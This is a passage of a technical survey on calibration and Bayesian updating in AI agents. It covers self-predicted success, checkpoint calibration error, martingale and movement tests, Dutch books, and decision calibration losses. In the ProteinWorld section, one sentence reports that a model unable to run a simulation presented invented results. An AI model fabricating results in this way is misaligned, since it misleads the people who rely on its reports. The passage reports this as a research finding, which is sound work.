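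Agents can undo mistakes, so a bad step does not always ruin a run. In about 60% of the ALFWorld runs with an error, the agent later got at least as close to the goal as it had been before the error. But only 8–10% of the runs with an error eventually succeeded, which Lin and colleagues attribute to the steps spent on repairs. Testing whether an agent can judge its prospects therefore requires asking about the whole run.

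### Agents' predictions of their own success

An agent does not know whether a run will succeed until the end, so a researcher can treat success as a hidden state and the agent's stated chance of success as a belief about it. Success depends partly on what the agent does next, but the usual calibration tests still apply.

In February 2026, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues tried this on 100 difficult programming tasks (*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*). One agent wrote the code, and a separate agent built on the same model estimated the chance that the code would pass the tests.

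| Model | Actual success | Estimate a quarter of the way through | Estimate three quarters through | Estimate on reviewing the finished code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 67% | 47% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58% | 17% | 61% |

The estimates fell during the run, which brought them closer to the true success rates for GPT and Gemini, but they fell about as much in runs that succeeded as in runs that failed. Calibration can therefore improve without the agent learning which runs are going badly. Researchers measure how well estimates separate successes from failures using *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5, and the reviews of finished code scored only 0.51 to 0.58.

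Telling the reviewer to look for bugs reduced ECE from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. GPT just lowered its estimates overall, and rescaling its ordinary reviews afterwards worked better, reducing ECE to 0.01. Claude's and Gemini's estimates fell more on failed tasks, but with 100 tasks neither difference was statistically significant.

Agents doing web research judged their work better once it was finished. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked five open models for their confidence at every step. Final confidence had an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, the AUROC was at most 0.60, and the agents' confidence averaged 77%, although only 31% of runs succeeded. The agents often switched to a different line of search, so their early confidence was often about one they later abandoned. In programming tasks, where early actions are harder to undo,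 three of the models had AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.78 at the halfway point. Someone monitoring a live agent could not apply these halfway figures directly, because the halfway point is known only after a run ends.

Newer models are still overconfident. *EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) tested eight, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, on 100 tasks in simulated homes. The models forecast which parts of the task they would complete and gave their confidence that the forecast was exactly right. Even after the run, when they only had to judge what they had done, ECE ranged from 0.09 to 0.35. When a model wrongly reported that its last action had made progress, its confidence in an unchanged forecast rose on average. These figures weight every task equally, so longer runs do not count for more.

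### Checkpoint calibration error

In August 2026, Lin and colleagues proposed *trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error* (TC-ECE) for predictions like these. At chosen checkpoints in each run, such as every step, the agent states its chance of eventual success. TC-ECE pairs each of these beliefs with the run's final outcome, pools the pairs into one set of bins and computes ordinary ECE. Lin and colleagues recommend resampling whole runs to get an interval for TC-ECE.

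Two of the four models tested answered questions that required looking up several articles, with at most six steps, and the other two worked on ALFWorld, with at most 50. For Qwen2.5-32B on the questions, TC-ECE was 0.125, but this is an average, and the figures varied considerably from step to step.

| Step | Runs reaching it | Average stated chance of success | Actual success | Stated minus actual |
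|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 0.49 | 0.66 | −0.17 |
| 2 | 299 | 0.63 | 0.66 | −0.03 |
| 3 | 256 | 0.84 | 0.68 | +0.16 |
| 4 | 55 | 0.62 | 0.35 | +0.28 |
| 5 | 29 | 0.56 | 0.28 | +0.28 |
| 6 | 15 | 0.45 | 0.13 | +0.32 |

Easy questions end early, so the runs that reach step 5 or 6 are mostly failures. The model lowered its estimates at those steps, but they were still far too high. Pooling mixes them with the much more numerous early estimates, which were too low. Recalibrating all the estimates together cut TC-ECE to 0.028 but left the gap at step 6 at +0.41.

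All four models were overconfident late in their runs.

| Model and task | Early gap | Late gap |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, questions | −0.10 | +0.29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, questions | +0.25 | +0.61 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | −0.12 | +0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | +0.30 | +0.83 |

Gemini's late figure rests on only 13 beliefs. Computing a separate ECE for each step would not have reliably revealed this pattern. On the questions, Qwen's worst step had an ECE 2.3 times the pooled value, but a simulated calibrated predictor typically gives a ratio of 2.2 because small groups have large chance errors. The signed gap needs far fewer cases and also shows the direction of the error.

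Lin and colleagues also compared stated confidence with a baseline that predicts success from the step number alone. On the questions, the baseline was better calibrated than Qwen (0.046 against 0.125) and slightly worse at ranking runs, but neither difference was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Gemini ranked runs better than the baseline but was much worse calibrated. On ALFWorld, the baseline was better at both calibration and ranking, with an AUROC of 0.76 against 0.53 for Qwen and 0.77 against 0.29 for Llama. Llama's AUROC is below 0.5 because it tended to be more confident in runs that failed.

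The baseline must not use the total length of the run, because nobody knows that length until the run ends, and using it breaks Dawid's rule. Adding it on the questions raised the AUROC from 0.56 to 0.65, but only because long runs usually fail.

Long runs also get more weight in TC-ECE because they contribute more beliefs. Llama succeeded in 32% of its ALFWorld runs, but only 11% of its beliefs came from those runs. An agent with the same runs that always gave a 32% chance of success would be calibrated if each run counted equally, but overconfident by 21 percentage points if each belief counted equally. Lin and colleagues suggest reporting TC-ECE with both weightings.

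### Foresight, episode depth and task difficulty

An agent's confidence can be higher in successful runs because it recognises easy tasks, because successful runs end sooner, or because it can tell that the present attempt is going well. Only the third explanation involves foresight about the attempt itself. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) separates the three explanations by having the agent attempt each task several times and restricting which beliefs the AUROC compares.

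| Beliefs compared | What can raise the AUROC |
|---|---|
| Any from a success with any from a failure | Task difficulty, episode depth, foresight |
| Average confidence on different tasks | Mainly task difficulty |
| Successes and failures on the same task | Episode depth, foresight |
| The same, at the same step number | Foresight |

Hathidara trained Qwen2.5-7B on ALFWorld with a reward based on the Brier score of its predictions. ECE fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the version of the reward. Much of this drop came from learning the average success rate. Only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful runs, and mean confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, also show that calibration can improve with little gain in discrimination. On a set of very hard exam questions, a model they fitted to the agent's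 token probabilities had an ECE of 0.03 and an AUROC of 0.64, compared with 0.66 and 0.61 for the agent's stated confidence.

Hathidara's agent also became better at ranking. Over the first three steps, AUROC across all runs rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. Episode depth does not help at that stage, since a baseline using only the step number scores 0.50. But AUROC among attempts at the same task did not detectably improve, so the agent had mainly learned to recognise sooner which tasks it would fail. That comparison rests on only 7 to 13 tasks per version, too few to rule out a modest gain. In TextWorld, a different text game, same-task AUROC rose by 0.07 over the first three steps.

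In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) predicted success from the internal activations of three open programming models. The best method in each setting had an AUROC between 0.70 and 0.84 and beat predictions from token probabilities. But each model attempted each task only once, so the activations may encode how hard the task is rather than how well the attempt is going. A predictor of difficulty can help decide which tasks to give to a person, but it can't help choose between two attempts at the same task.

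## Checking belief updates against Bayes' rule

Evaluators can't run calibration tests until outcomes are known, and the outcomes of beliefs from one episode are correlated. Bayes' rule restricts how a belief may change from one observation to the next, and evaluators can check those changes without learning the true state.

### The martingale property

If an agent expects its next observation to make it more confident, it should be more confident already. A rational belief therefore equals the average of the beliefs that may follow it:

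E[bₜ₊₁ | everything observed up to step t] = bₜ

Here bₜ is the probability, at step t, that some fixed claim is true. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a *martingale*.

In the Tiger problem, an agent that has heard one sound from the left gives probability 0.85 to the tiger being there. The next sound comes from the left with probability 0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.745 and raises the belief to 0.970. Otherwise it comes from the right and lowers the belief to 0.5. The average is

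0.745 × 0.970 + 0.255 × 0.5 = 0.85.

The agent that assumes the sounds are right 85% of the time, when the true figure is 65%, fails this test. After one sound from the left, the next comes from the left only 54.5% of the time, so the agent's belief falls from 0.85 to an average of 0.756. An evaluator who saw this over many games could tell that the agent was overconfident without looking behind the doors.

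The evaluator should use a claim whose truth can't change, such as where the agent started. In the corridor example, moving east lowers the agent's probability of being on square 1 from 0.33 to 0.07 on average, as it should, because the agent has probably left that square.

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turn the property into a single number by fitting a straight line to many updates:

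change in belief = β₀ + β₁ × earlier belief + error

The slope β₁ is the Martingale Score, which averages zero for a rational agent. A positive score indicates *entrenchment*, in which high beliefs tend to rise further and low ones to fall further. A negative score indicates *overreaction*, in which beliefs go too far and then come back. The overconfident agent's score at the second sound is −0.27. The slope misses a uniform drift. If every belief rises by 0.05, the score is zero even though the changes are entirely predictable.

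A rational agent's successive changes in belief are uncorrelated, even within one episode, so every step adds evidence. But the changes may be correlated if the agent is faulty, so resampling whole episodes is a safer way to compute confidence intervals.

### Movement and uncertainty

*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) derives another test from the martingale property. The *movement* in a step is the squared change in belief, and the *uncertainty* of a belief b is b(1 − b). For a rational agent, average movement equals the average fall in uncertainty. Movement is too high if an agent keeps changing its mind without becoming more certain, and too low if it becomes very certain through a series of small steps in the same direction.

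For the first sound in the Tiger problem, the movement is (0.85 − 0.5)² = 0.1225. Uncertainty falls by the same amount, from 0.25 to 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.1275.

| Step | Average movement | Average fall in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| First sound, exact beliefs | 0.1225 | 0.1225 |
| First sound, overconfident agent | 0.1225 | 0.1225 |
| Second sound, exact beliefs | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Second sound, overconfident agent | 0.064 | −0.002 |

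The overconfident agent passes at the first sound because a step that starts from 0.5 always passes. Movement minus the fall in uncertainty equals (2b − 1)(b − b′), where b is the old belief and b′ is the new one, and this is zero whenever b is 0.5. Even an agent that jumped from 0.5 to 0.99 after one sound would pass.

If the truth comes out at the end, the total movement should, on average, equal the uncertainty at the start, which is 0.25 for an agent that begins at 0.5. Augenblick and Rabin advise against an ordinary test of the average until the total movement in the data reaches at least 3, which would take about 12 games that start at 0.5. They applied their test to more than 3,000 people forecasting nearly 300 geopolitical events and found 20% more movement than the fall in uncertainty.

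### Wrong beliefs that pass

An agent that never changes its belief passes both tests, because its movement and its fall in uncertainty are both zero. The agent that confuses left with right also passes both, because its probability for the left is always the exact posterior for the right, and therefore rises and falls just as a rational belief would.

The test can detect the reversed agent if the revealed state is added as a final belief of 1 or 0. After a sound from the left, this agent assigns a probability of 0.15 to the tiger being on the left, but the tiger is there 85% of the time. The average movement in this last step is 0.6175, which is the agent's Brier score for the single event, while uncertainty falls by only 0.1275. The agent that always reports 0.5 still passes because it is calibrated.

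Augenblick and Rabin see some advantage in this leniency, because the test does not penalize a person who missed a piece of news but whose beliefs are rational given everything else. For an AI agent that received the observation in its prompt, though, ignoring it is usually a fault, and detecting that requires a different test.

### How noise imitates overreaction

Both tests assume that the evaluator knows the agent's beliefs exactly. Suppose an agent's beliefs are exact, but each report of them is randomly 0.1 too high or too low. At the first sound, these errors raise the average measured movement from 0.1225 to 0.1425. The fall in uncertainty stays at 0.1225, because the errors lower the measured uncertainty by 0.01 both before and after the sound. A perfectly rational agent therefore seems to move 16% too much.

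In general, independent errors with variance σ² add 2σ² to the excess movement in each step. They also push the Martingale Score of a rational agent down to

−σ² / (variance of the true beliefs + σ²)

because a report that happens to be too high tends to precede a lower one. If the reports after the first sound are off by 0.1 in this way, the score at the next step is −0.08.

In Augenblick and Rabin's simulations, moderate noise in reported beliefs had little effect on measured movement. Even when the middle 95% of reports of a 0.5 belief spanned 20 percentage points, measured movement was only 8% too high. But studies of language models often use a second model to extract beliefs from written reasoning, which can add much more noise.

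Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, worked out corrections for both measures. For the Martingale Score, they use the belief from one step earlier:

corrected score = Cov(bₜ₊₁ − bₜ, bₜ₋₁) / Cov(bₜ, bₜ₋₁)

The error in bₜ₋₁ affects neither bₜ nor bₜ₊₁, so it no longer creates a false relationship. For movement, they estimate the noise from successive changes. An error that makes one report too high increases the change before it and decreases the change after it, so noise makes the product of neighbouring changes negative on average. They multiply that average by −2 to estimate 2σ², then subtract the result from the measured movement.

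They tested the corrections on a simulated agent with exact beliefs, adding about as much noise as they had found in the language-model data.

| Measure | Uncorrected | Corrected | 95% interval after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Martingale Score | −0.035 | +0.002 | −0.003 to +0.007 |
| Excess movement | +0.024 | −0.001 | −0.004 to +0.002 |

The corrections cannot distinguish errors in measuring a belief from random changes in the belief itself. Augenblick and Rabin suggest that large random changes in a person's real beliefs should count as irrational. By that standard, the correction would understate the irrationality of an agent that names a different top suspect each time it is asked, as the Mafia players often did. The movement correction can also remove some real overreaction, since an agent that overreacts and then reverses itself also produces consecutive changes in opposite directions.

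### Entrenchment and overreaction in language models

In December 2025, He and colleagues reported widespread entrenchment. They tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on questions about future events, opinions from the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, and whether a conference would accept a paper. GPT-4o read each step of a model's reasoning and rated the model's belief from 0 to 1.

When the models reasoned alone in writing, 51 of the 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject had positive Martingale Scores. The average was 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for paper decisions and 0.103 for opinions. At a score of 0.10, a belief of 0.8 gains 0.06 more in each reasoning step, on average, than a belief of 0.2. Telling the models to think critically lowered the average score only from 0.075 to 0.072. But when two copies of a model debated the forecasting questions, none of the 18 scores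 differed significantly from zero, and 12 were negative.

Random noise in the judge's ratings lowers the score, so it does not explain the entrenchment, and correcting for it would make the positive results larger. A systematic bias in the judge could explain some of the entrenchment. If a model expresses an opinion tentatively at first and firmly at the end, the judge may record growing confidence even though the model's belief has not changed. The judge's ratings correlated well with those of two human raters (0.88 and 0.72), but people might misread the change of tone in the same way.

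Akke and colleagues found the opposite in September 2026. They asked five newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, to find the best protein, molecule or chemical reaction in a large set of candidates. In each of ten rounds, the model chose a few experiments and saw the results. A judge model read the tested model's reasoning and estimated the probability that the tested model gave to each option, such as a particular solvent, being part of the best candidate.

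The belief analysis covers six of the study's seven datasets, because beliefs were too hard to extract from the reasoning on the other one. Even after correction for noise, all five models overreacted on all six. Their beliefs moved about three times as much in the first update as in later ones. A large first move can be rational, since there is most to learn at the start, but the movement exceeded the fall in uncertainty at every step.

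Akke and colleagues obtained similar results when they inferred beliefs from the experiments the models chose. These results are weaker evidence because a good experimenter may test an option to learn about it rather than because it is probably the best.

The two studies differ most in what changed the models' beliefs. In He and colleagues' study, the model received no new evidence while it reasoned, so any change came from its own reasoning. In the biochemical tasks, new data arrived before every update. Both results could therefore be right, since models may become more confident in an existing opinion as they reason but still give too much weight to new data.

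Prior knowledge could also matter, since a model that knows the subject has more existing beliefs to hold on to, but the arrival of data is the more likely explanation. Akke and colleagues replaced chemical names with generic labels in one version of the task and disguised the whole task as a search over unrelated words in another, and the models overreacted in every version. Neither study ran both settings on the same models, so differences between older and newer models could account for part of the contrast.

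The strength of the evidence may matter too. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets. A handful of noisy experiments out of thousands of possible ones is weak evidence, so the overreaction in the biochemical tasks may not extend to an agent that receives a decisive test result.

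A model's own output can also shift its beliefs without adding new information. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, had Llama 3.1 8B answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with its earlier answers in the context. Its average probabilities drifted for about the first five answers and then settled. An evaluator who asks an agent for its belief several times in one conversation could mistake this drift for a response to evidence.

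### Dutch books

The tests so far follow one belief over time. Coherence also restricts the probabilities an agent gives to related claims at the same moment. If those probabilities conflict, the agent is open to a *Dutch book*, the kind of sure-loss bet described earlier for the Tiger problem.

*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) looked for Dutch books in three models' forecasts, using ten scenarios for each of three rules. These answers came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which received each question in a separate conversation.

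| Rule | One question | Related question |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite must total 100% | China blockades or quarantines Taiwan before September 2026: 35% | It does not: 88% |
| A less demanding event must be at least as likely | Nvidia shares close below $150 on some day in 2026: 80% | They close below $140: 90% |
| Two wordings of one event must get the same probability | An India–Pakistan conflict causes at least 1,000 deaths before 2027: 3% | Its death toll reaches four figures: 10% |

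The probabilities in the top row total 123%, which means a certain loss of 0.23 on a pair of such bets.

For almost every combination of model and rule, more than half of the scenarios allowed a Dutch book when the questions came in separate conversations. When they came in one conversation, the share fell to 10% for Gemini and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B, an open model. Filbry and colleagues conclude that modern reasoning models are mostly coherent within a conversation.

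That conclusion is fair but modest. A model that can see its earlier answer of 35% can pass by subtracting it from 100%, whether or not 35% was a good forecast. The high failure rates across conversations don't necessarily show large inconsistencies. Any discrepancy counts as a failure, however small, and the models sampled their answers with some randomness, so even a nearly consistent model would often fail. One pair of wordings is also not quite equivalent, since a court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down.

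A model may act on beliefs that are incoherent. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) distinguishes incoherence from misreporting while testing reported beliefs with the law of iterated expectation, the principle behind the martingale property. A decision maker can sincerely hold beliefs that do not form a valid probability distribution. A Dutch book therefore shows that the reported probabilities need correcting, but not that the agent misreported its beliefs.

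### Distance from the exact posterior

Coherent beliefs can be wrong, and an agent can update in the right direction by the wrong amount. When the model of the environment is known, an evaluator can detect both faults by computing the exact posterior and comparing it with the agent's belief. Filbry and colleagues built ProteinWorld for this purpose. A program generates eight fictional kinds of protein, the distributions of their properties, and six experiments that measure those properties. The language model receives all the distributions, the starting probabilities and the results so far in its prompt, and must report the probability of each protein.

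They measured error by the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*:

KL = Σₛ p(s) · ln(p(s) / q(s))

where p is the exact posterior and q is the agent's belief. It equals the average amount by which the agent's logarithmic score is worse than the exact posterior's. It is zero when the two agree, and it becomes very large if the agent nearly rules out a state that is still plausible.

In the simpler version of ProteinWorld, a formula gives the exact posterior. In one example with four proteins, the posterior was 0.967 for one protein and 0.033 for another. With its reasoning mode off, Gemma 4 31B gave 0.643 and 0.357, a divergence of 0.32 from the exact posterior. It ranked the right protein first but gave it far too low a probability. With reasoning on, it gave 0.967 and 0.033.

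This example is typical of the wider results. Without reasoning, all five models diverged substantially from the posterior after only a few experiments. They also used their beliefs to choose the next experiment, and ended up giving the true protein a probability more than 30 percentage points lower than an exact Bayesian agent did. With reasoning, the three models that supported it had divergences close to zero, and Gemma 4 31B matched the Bayesian agent throughout.

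The harder version has no formula for the posterior, so even the reference answer comes from a simulation with many random samples. Filbry and colleagues give a worked example for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The last two rows are calculated from the probabilities above them, with each of Gemini's probabilities set to at least one in a million.

| Protein | Reference | Reasoning only | Reasoning, told not to simulate | Reasoning and code |
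|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 0.360 | 0.102 | 0.546 | 0.372 |
| Glycorectin | 0.216 | 0.008 | 0.454 | 0.214 |
| Luminase | 0.162 | 0.043 | 0.000 | 0.148 |
| Somatoplexin | 0.261 | 0.847 | 0.000 | 0.266 |
| Probability that would have to move | | 0.59 | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| KL divergence | | 1.07 | 4.9 | 0.001 |

With reasoning only, Gemini identified the need for a simulation but could not run one, and it reported invented results. When told not to simulate, it approximated by hand and wrongly ruled out two proteins. With a Python environment, it wrote and ran a correct simulation. Access to code brought its average divergence close to zero across all 40 runs of the harder version.

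The ranking of the two middle columns depends on the measure. Matching the reference requires moving less probability for the hand approximation, but its KL divergence is much worse because of the two zeros. KL is the better measure if the agent will keep collecting evidence, since a protein with zero probability stays at zero whatever the later results are.

ProteinWorld tests calculation more than judgment, because the prompt gives every distribution. An agent in an unfamiliar setting must also work out which observations are likely in which states, and a Python environment cannot supply that knowledge.

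*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) tested seven older open models with less help. In one task, a model saw 100 flips of a biased coin and predicted each next flip. If every bias is equally likely beforehand, the exact probability of heads after h heads in t flips is (h + 1)/(t + 2), so 15 heads in 20 flips gives 0.73. The smaller models' probabilities were often too close to 0.5. The larger models distinguished the coins more clearly, but their probabilities were often too close to 0 or 1.

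Another task had the models infer which of four types a film viewer belonged to from 50 ratings, then predict the viewer's rating of another film. Samanta and colleagues measured how much probability would have to move for the models' probabilities to match the posterior. For the viewer's type, this averaged 0.61 for the smallest Llama model and 0.45 for the largest. For the predicted rating, it rose from 0.28 for the smallest to 0.53 for the largest. A larger model can therefore have a better belief about a hidden state but make worse predictions from it. The exact distances are less informative, because the posterior used the full distribution of ratings for each type while the models saw only the averages.

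When nobody knows the correct model of the environment, an evaluator can build a substitute posterior from the agent's own judgments. Filbry and colleagues did this for a game of 20 Questions about animals. They asked the language model how likely each answer was for each animal, multiplied those probabilities, and compared the result with the model's overall judgment of which animals fitted. With reasoning, Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions. But a model that wrongly believed penguins could fly would make the same mistake in both judgments, so they would still agree.

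## What miscalibration costs a decision maker

A wrong probability does harm only if it changes what somebody does. Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance of rain on days when the real chance is 20%. People who take an umbrella only when rain is more likely than not will leave it at home either way. The measures in this section therefore express miscalibration as the payoff people lose by trusting the stated probabilities.

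### The loss in one decision task

A decision task is a set of actions with a payoff for each action in each hidden state. Someone who trusts a stated probability picks the action with the highest expected payoff at that probability. Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, replace each stated probability with the frequency observed among the cases that received it, and calculate how much more the same person would have earned:

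loss = Σₖ (nₖ/n) · [U(a*(ȳₖ), ȳₖ) − U(a*(pₖ), ȳₖ)]

Here nₖ of the n beliefs have the stated probability pₖ, and ȳₖ is the frequency of the event among them. The best action at probability p is a*(p), and U(a, ȳ) is the average payoff of action a when the event happens with frequency ȳ.

In Hu and Wu's main example, half the predictions are 0.4 and half are 0.6. The event happens in 20% of the first group and 80% of the second, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.2. Suppose the payoff is 1 for an action that matches the outcome and 0 otherwise, so that the best action changes at a probability of 0.5. Correcting 0.4 to 0.2 and 0.6 to 0.8 moves neither prediction across 0.5, so it changes no actions, and the loss from miscalibration is zero.

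Now suppose that protection costs 0.3 and prevents a harm that would cost 1. Protection is worth buying when the probability of harm is above 0.3. When the stated probability is 0.4, the user pays 0.3 for protection, but going without it would have cost only 0.2 on average. When the stated probability is 0.6, buying is right with or without the correction. The user therefore wastes 0.1 on average in half the cases, for an overall average loss of 0.05.

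In the Tiger problem, the loss can be much larger. Suppose the agent that believes the sounds are right 85% of the time, when the true figure is 65%, has one action left after hearing two sounds. It opens a door whenever the sounds agree, which happens in 54.5% of games. Opening has an average payoff of −14.7 in those games, compared with −1 for listening, so miscalibration lowers the agent's average score by about 7.5 points per game.

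### The worst case over all tasks

Evaluators often don't know which decisions an agent's beliefs will be used for. Hu and Wu's *calibration decision loss* (CDL) is the largest loss from miscalibration over all tasks with payoffs between 0 and 1. These limits only set the scale, since multiplying every payoff by ten multiplies the loss by ten. CDL is zero exactly when the beliefs are calibrated.

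For the predictions of 0.4 and 0.6, the worst task lets the user bet on the event, bet against it, or take a sure payment. A winning bet pays 1. If the sure payment is 0.61 and the stated probability is 0.4, betting against the event seems to be worth 0.6, so the user takes the payment. The bet would have won 80% of the time, so the user loses 0.19 on average. The loss is the same at a stated probability of 0.6. As the sure payment falls towards 0.6, the loss approaches 0.2. No task with payoffs in the permitted range produces a larger loss, so the CDL is 0.2.

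Hu and Wu show that a linear program can find the worst task for any record. For the card game with five stated probabilities and an ECE of 0.11, the CDL is 0.055. Part of this loss is due to chance, since even a calibrated agent would show some loss over 100 hands.

### What a reported ECE implies

ECE limits CDL on both sides:

ECE² ≤ CDL ≤ 2 × ECE

Suppose a stated probability is off by g and payoffs lie between 0 and 1. The expected payoff of any action is then off by at most g. The chosen action may be up to g worse than it looked, and the best action up to g better, so the chosen action's expected payoff is at most 2g below the best action's.

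The lower limit comes from a task in which the user names a number a and receives a payoff of 1 minus the squared difference between a and the outcome (1 or 0). A trusting user names the stated probability, and the loss is the average squared gap between stated probability and frequency. This loss is the reliability term of the Brier score, and it is never smaller than ECE².

Gopalan and Hu give an example close to each limit. The first two rows below show these examples with an error of 0.1, and the third repeats the first with an error of 0.01.

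| Agent | ECE | CDL |
|---|---|---|
| Always says 0.5 when the event happens 60% of the time | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| States probabilities spread evenly from 0.1 to 1, each 0.1 too high | 0.10 | at most 0.011 |
| Always says 0.5 when the event happens 51% of the time | 0.01 | 0.02 |

In the top row, someone choosing which way to bet is indifferent at 0.5. If they bet against the event, they win 40% of the time instead of 60%, and they repeat this mistake in every case. In the second row, a decision with one threshold is wrong only when the belief is less than 0.1 above that threshold, which happens for about a ninth of beliefs. ECE also counts the errors in the other beliefs, although those errors don't change the decision. The agent in the second row has ten times the ECE of the agent in the third row but a smaller CDL, so ranking agents by ECE can put them in the wrong order for decision making.

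If an agent's ECE is 0.01, nobody with payoffs between 0 and 1 loses more than 0.02 per decision by trusting it. A large ECE is less informative. If the ECE is 0.2, users would lose at least 0.04 on some task, but they may lose nothing on the task that matters to them. The upper limit can also be well above the actual loss. The overconfident Tiger agent has an ECE of 0.106 after two sounds, and payoffs in that problem span 110 points, so the limit is about 23 points per game, three times the actual loss.

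These limits hold for ECE computed separately at each stated probability. They can fail for binned ECE, because opposite errors can cancel within a bin. With a single bin, the card game's ECE is 0.01, which would limit its CDL to 0.02, but its CDL is 0.055. A small smooth calibration error doesn't guarantee a small CDL either. The Tiger agent that reports 0.501 when the tiger is on the left and 0.499 when it is on the right has a smooth calibration error of about 0.0005 and a CDL of 0.499.

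### Regret against a fixed prediction

CDL compares a user who trusts the agent's probabilities with one who has learned how often the event actually occurs at each stated probability. *U-calibration*, which Kleinberg and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a weaker benchmark: a user who replaces all the agent's probabilities with the best single prediction. U-calibration error is the most this user could earn beyond what the trusting user earns, over all tasks with payoffs between 0 and 1. It is never larger than CDL.

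U-calibration error can be zero even when beliefs are badly miscalibrated. In an example from Hu and Wu, an event happens half the time, and the agent predicts 0.75 when it will happen and 0.25 when it won't. The best fixed prediction is 0.5. If a task's threshold lies between 0.25 and 0.75, a user who trusts the agent makes the right choice every time. If it lies outside that range, the user acts as if the prediction were always 0.5. Trusting the agent is therefore never worse than using the fixed prediction, so the U-calibration error is zero.

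However, the ECE is 0.25, and some users lose a lot. Suppose a user can choose between a bet that pays 1 if the event happens and a sure 0.8. When the stated probability is 0.75, the user takes the 0.8, although the bet would have won every time, and so gives up 0.2 on each such decision. Someone who always assumed a probability of 0.5 would also take the 0.8, so this loss does not count towards U-calibration error.

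U-calibration is useful for checking whether an agent's beliefs are better than none. The overconfident Tiger agent fails this check because, with one action left, it loses about 8.5 points on average, while someone who ignored the sounds would always listen and lose 1 point.

### Decision calibration for beliefs over many states

Hu and Wu's main results concern a single yes-or-no event. With many hidden states, being safe for every possible task requires whole-distribution calibration, which is impractical to test. In *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021) avoid this requirement by first choosing a family of tasks. An agent is *decision calibrated* for the family if its beliefs give the correct average loss for every task in it, both under the best rule for that task and under the best rules for the other tasks.

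When an AI system's beliefs give the correct average loss for every decision rule in a family, users know in advance how much they will lose on average, which matters when outcomes arrive late or never. Users who act on the beliefs also cannot do better by switching to another rule in the family. Acting on the beliefs gives the lowest expected loss according to those beliefs, so it also gives the lowest actual average loss.

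Zhao and colleagues prove that the three kinds of calibration described earlier for beliefs over several states are all special cases.

| Kind of calibration | Tasks for which it is sufficient |
|---|---|
| Top-state | Name a state, or abstain at a fixed cost |
| Each-state | Say yes or no about one particular state, or abstain |
| Whole-distribution | Every task |

The diagnostic agent described earlier passes the top-state check but gives a dangerous infection a probability of 0.1 when 30% of such patients have it. Suppose an urgent test carries a loss of 0.2 and missing the infection carries a loss of 1. A doctor who trusts the agent skips the test and expects an average loss of 0.1. The actual average loss is 0.3, compared with 0.2 if the doctor had tested every such patient.

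The agent that looks for an object under three cups passes the check for each cup but fails on tasks that involve two cups at once. Suppose a ticket costs 0.25, pays 1 if the object is under cup 1, and loses a further 1 if it is under cup 3. The agent buys the ticket only when it gives cups 1 and 2 a probability of 0.5 each. It expects to gain 0.25 on average but actually gains 0.55, because the object is under cup 1 in 80% of those cases. The error favours the agent here, but if the ticket were on cup 2 instead of cup 1, the agent would gain 0.30 less than it expects.

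Decision calibration is easier to test because it groups beliefs by the action they lead to, as with the risk categories in the Wisconsin schools, so a task with three actions has only three groups. Within each group, the average belief should match the frequencies of the states. The test has to cover every grouping that some three-action task could produce, but these groupings have straight boundaries. Zhao and colleagues prove that the number of cases needed grows only polynomially with the number of actions and states.

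They also provide a method that finds the grouping with the largest errors, corrects the average belief in each group, and repeats. They tried it on a network that classifies photographs of skin lesions into seven categories. In an example where a hospital decides whether to treat, the actual loss was generally much greater than the loss expected from the network's probabilities, but the two almost matched after correction. Across 500 randomly generated tasks with three possible actions, the correction reduced the gap between expected and actual loss but improved the decisions only slightly.

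The guarantee holds on average over cases, so an individual patient may still get a bad decision. It also assumes that the loss is linear in what the agent predicts. This is always true when the agent gives a probability for each of a finite number of states. It can fail when the agent predicts only the average of a continuous quantity, such as the return on an investment, and large losses do disproportionate harm.

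Tang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Dimension-Free Decision Calibration for Nonlinear Loss Functions*, handle such cases by having the agent predict m features of the outcome that together determine the loss. If users always take the action that looks best, the number of cases needed to test decision calibration grows at least in proportion to √m, and m may be infinite. That number does not depend on m if users instead choose randomly, with probabilities proportional to e^(−β × expected loss). With β = 10 and expected losses of 0.30 and 0.31, such a user picks the better action 52.5% of the time. A tiny change in the prediction then changes the probabilities only slightly instead of reversing the choice.

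### How many cases a test of decision loss needs

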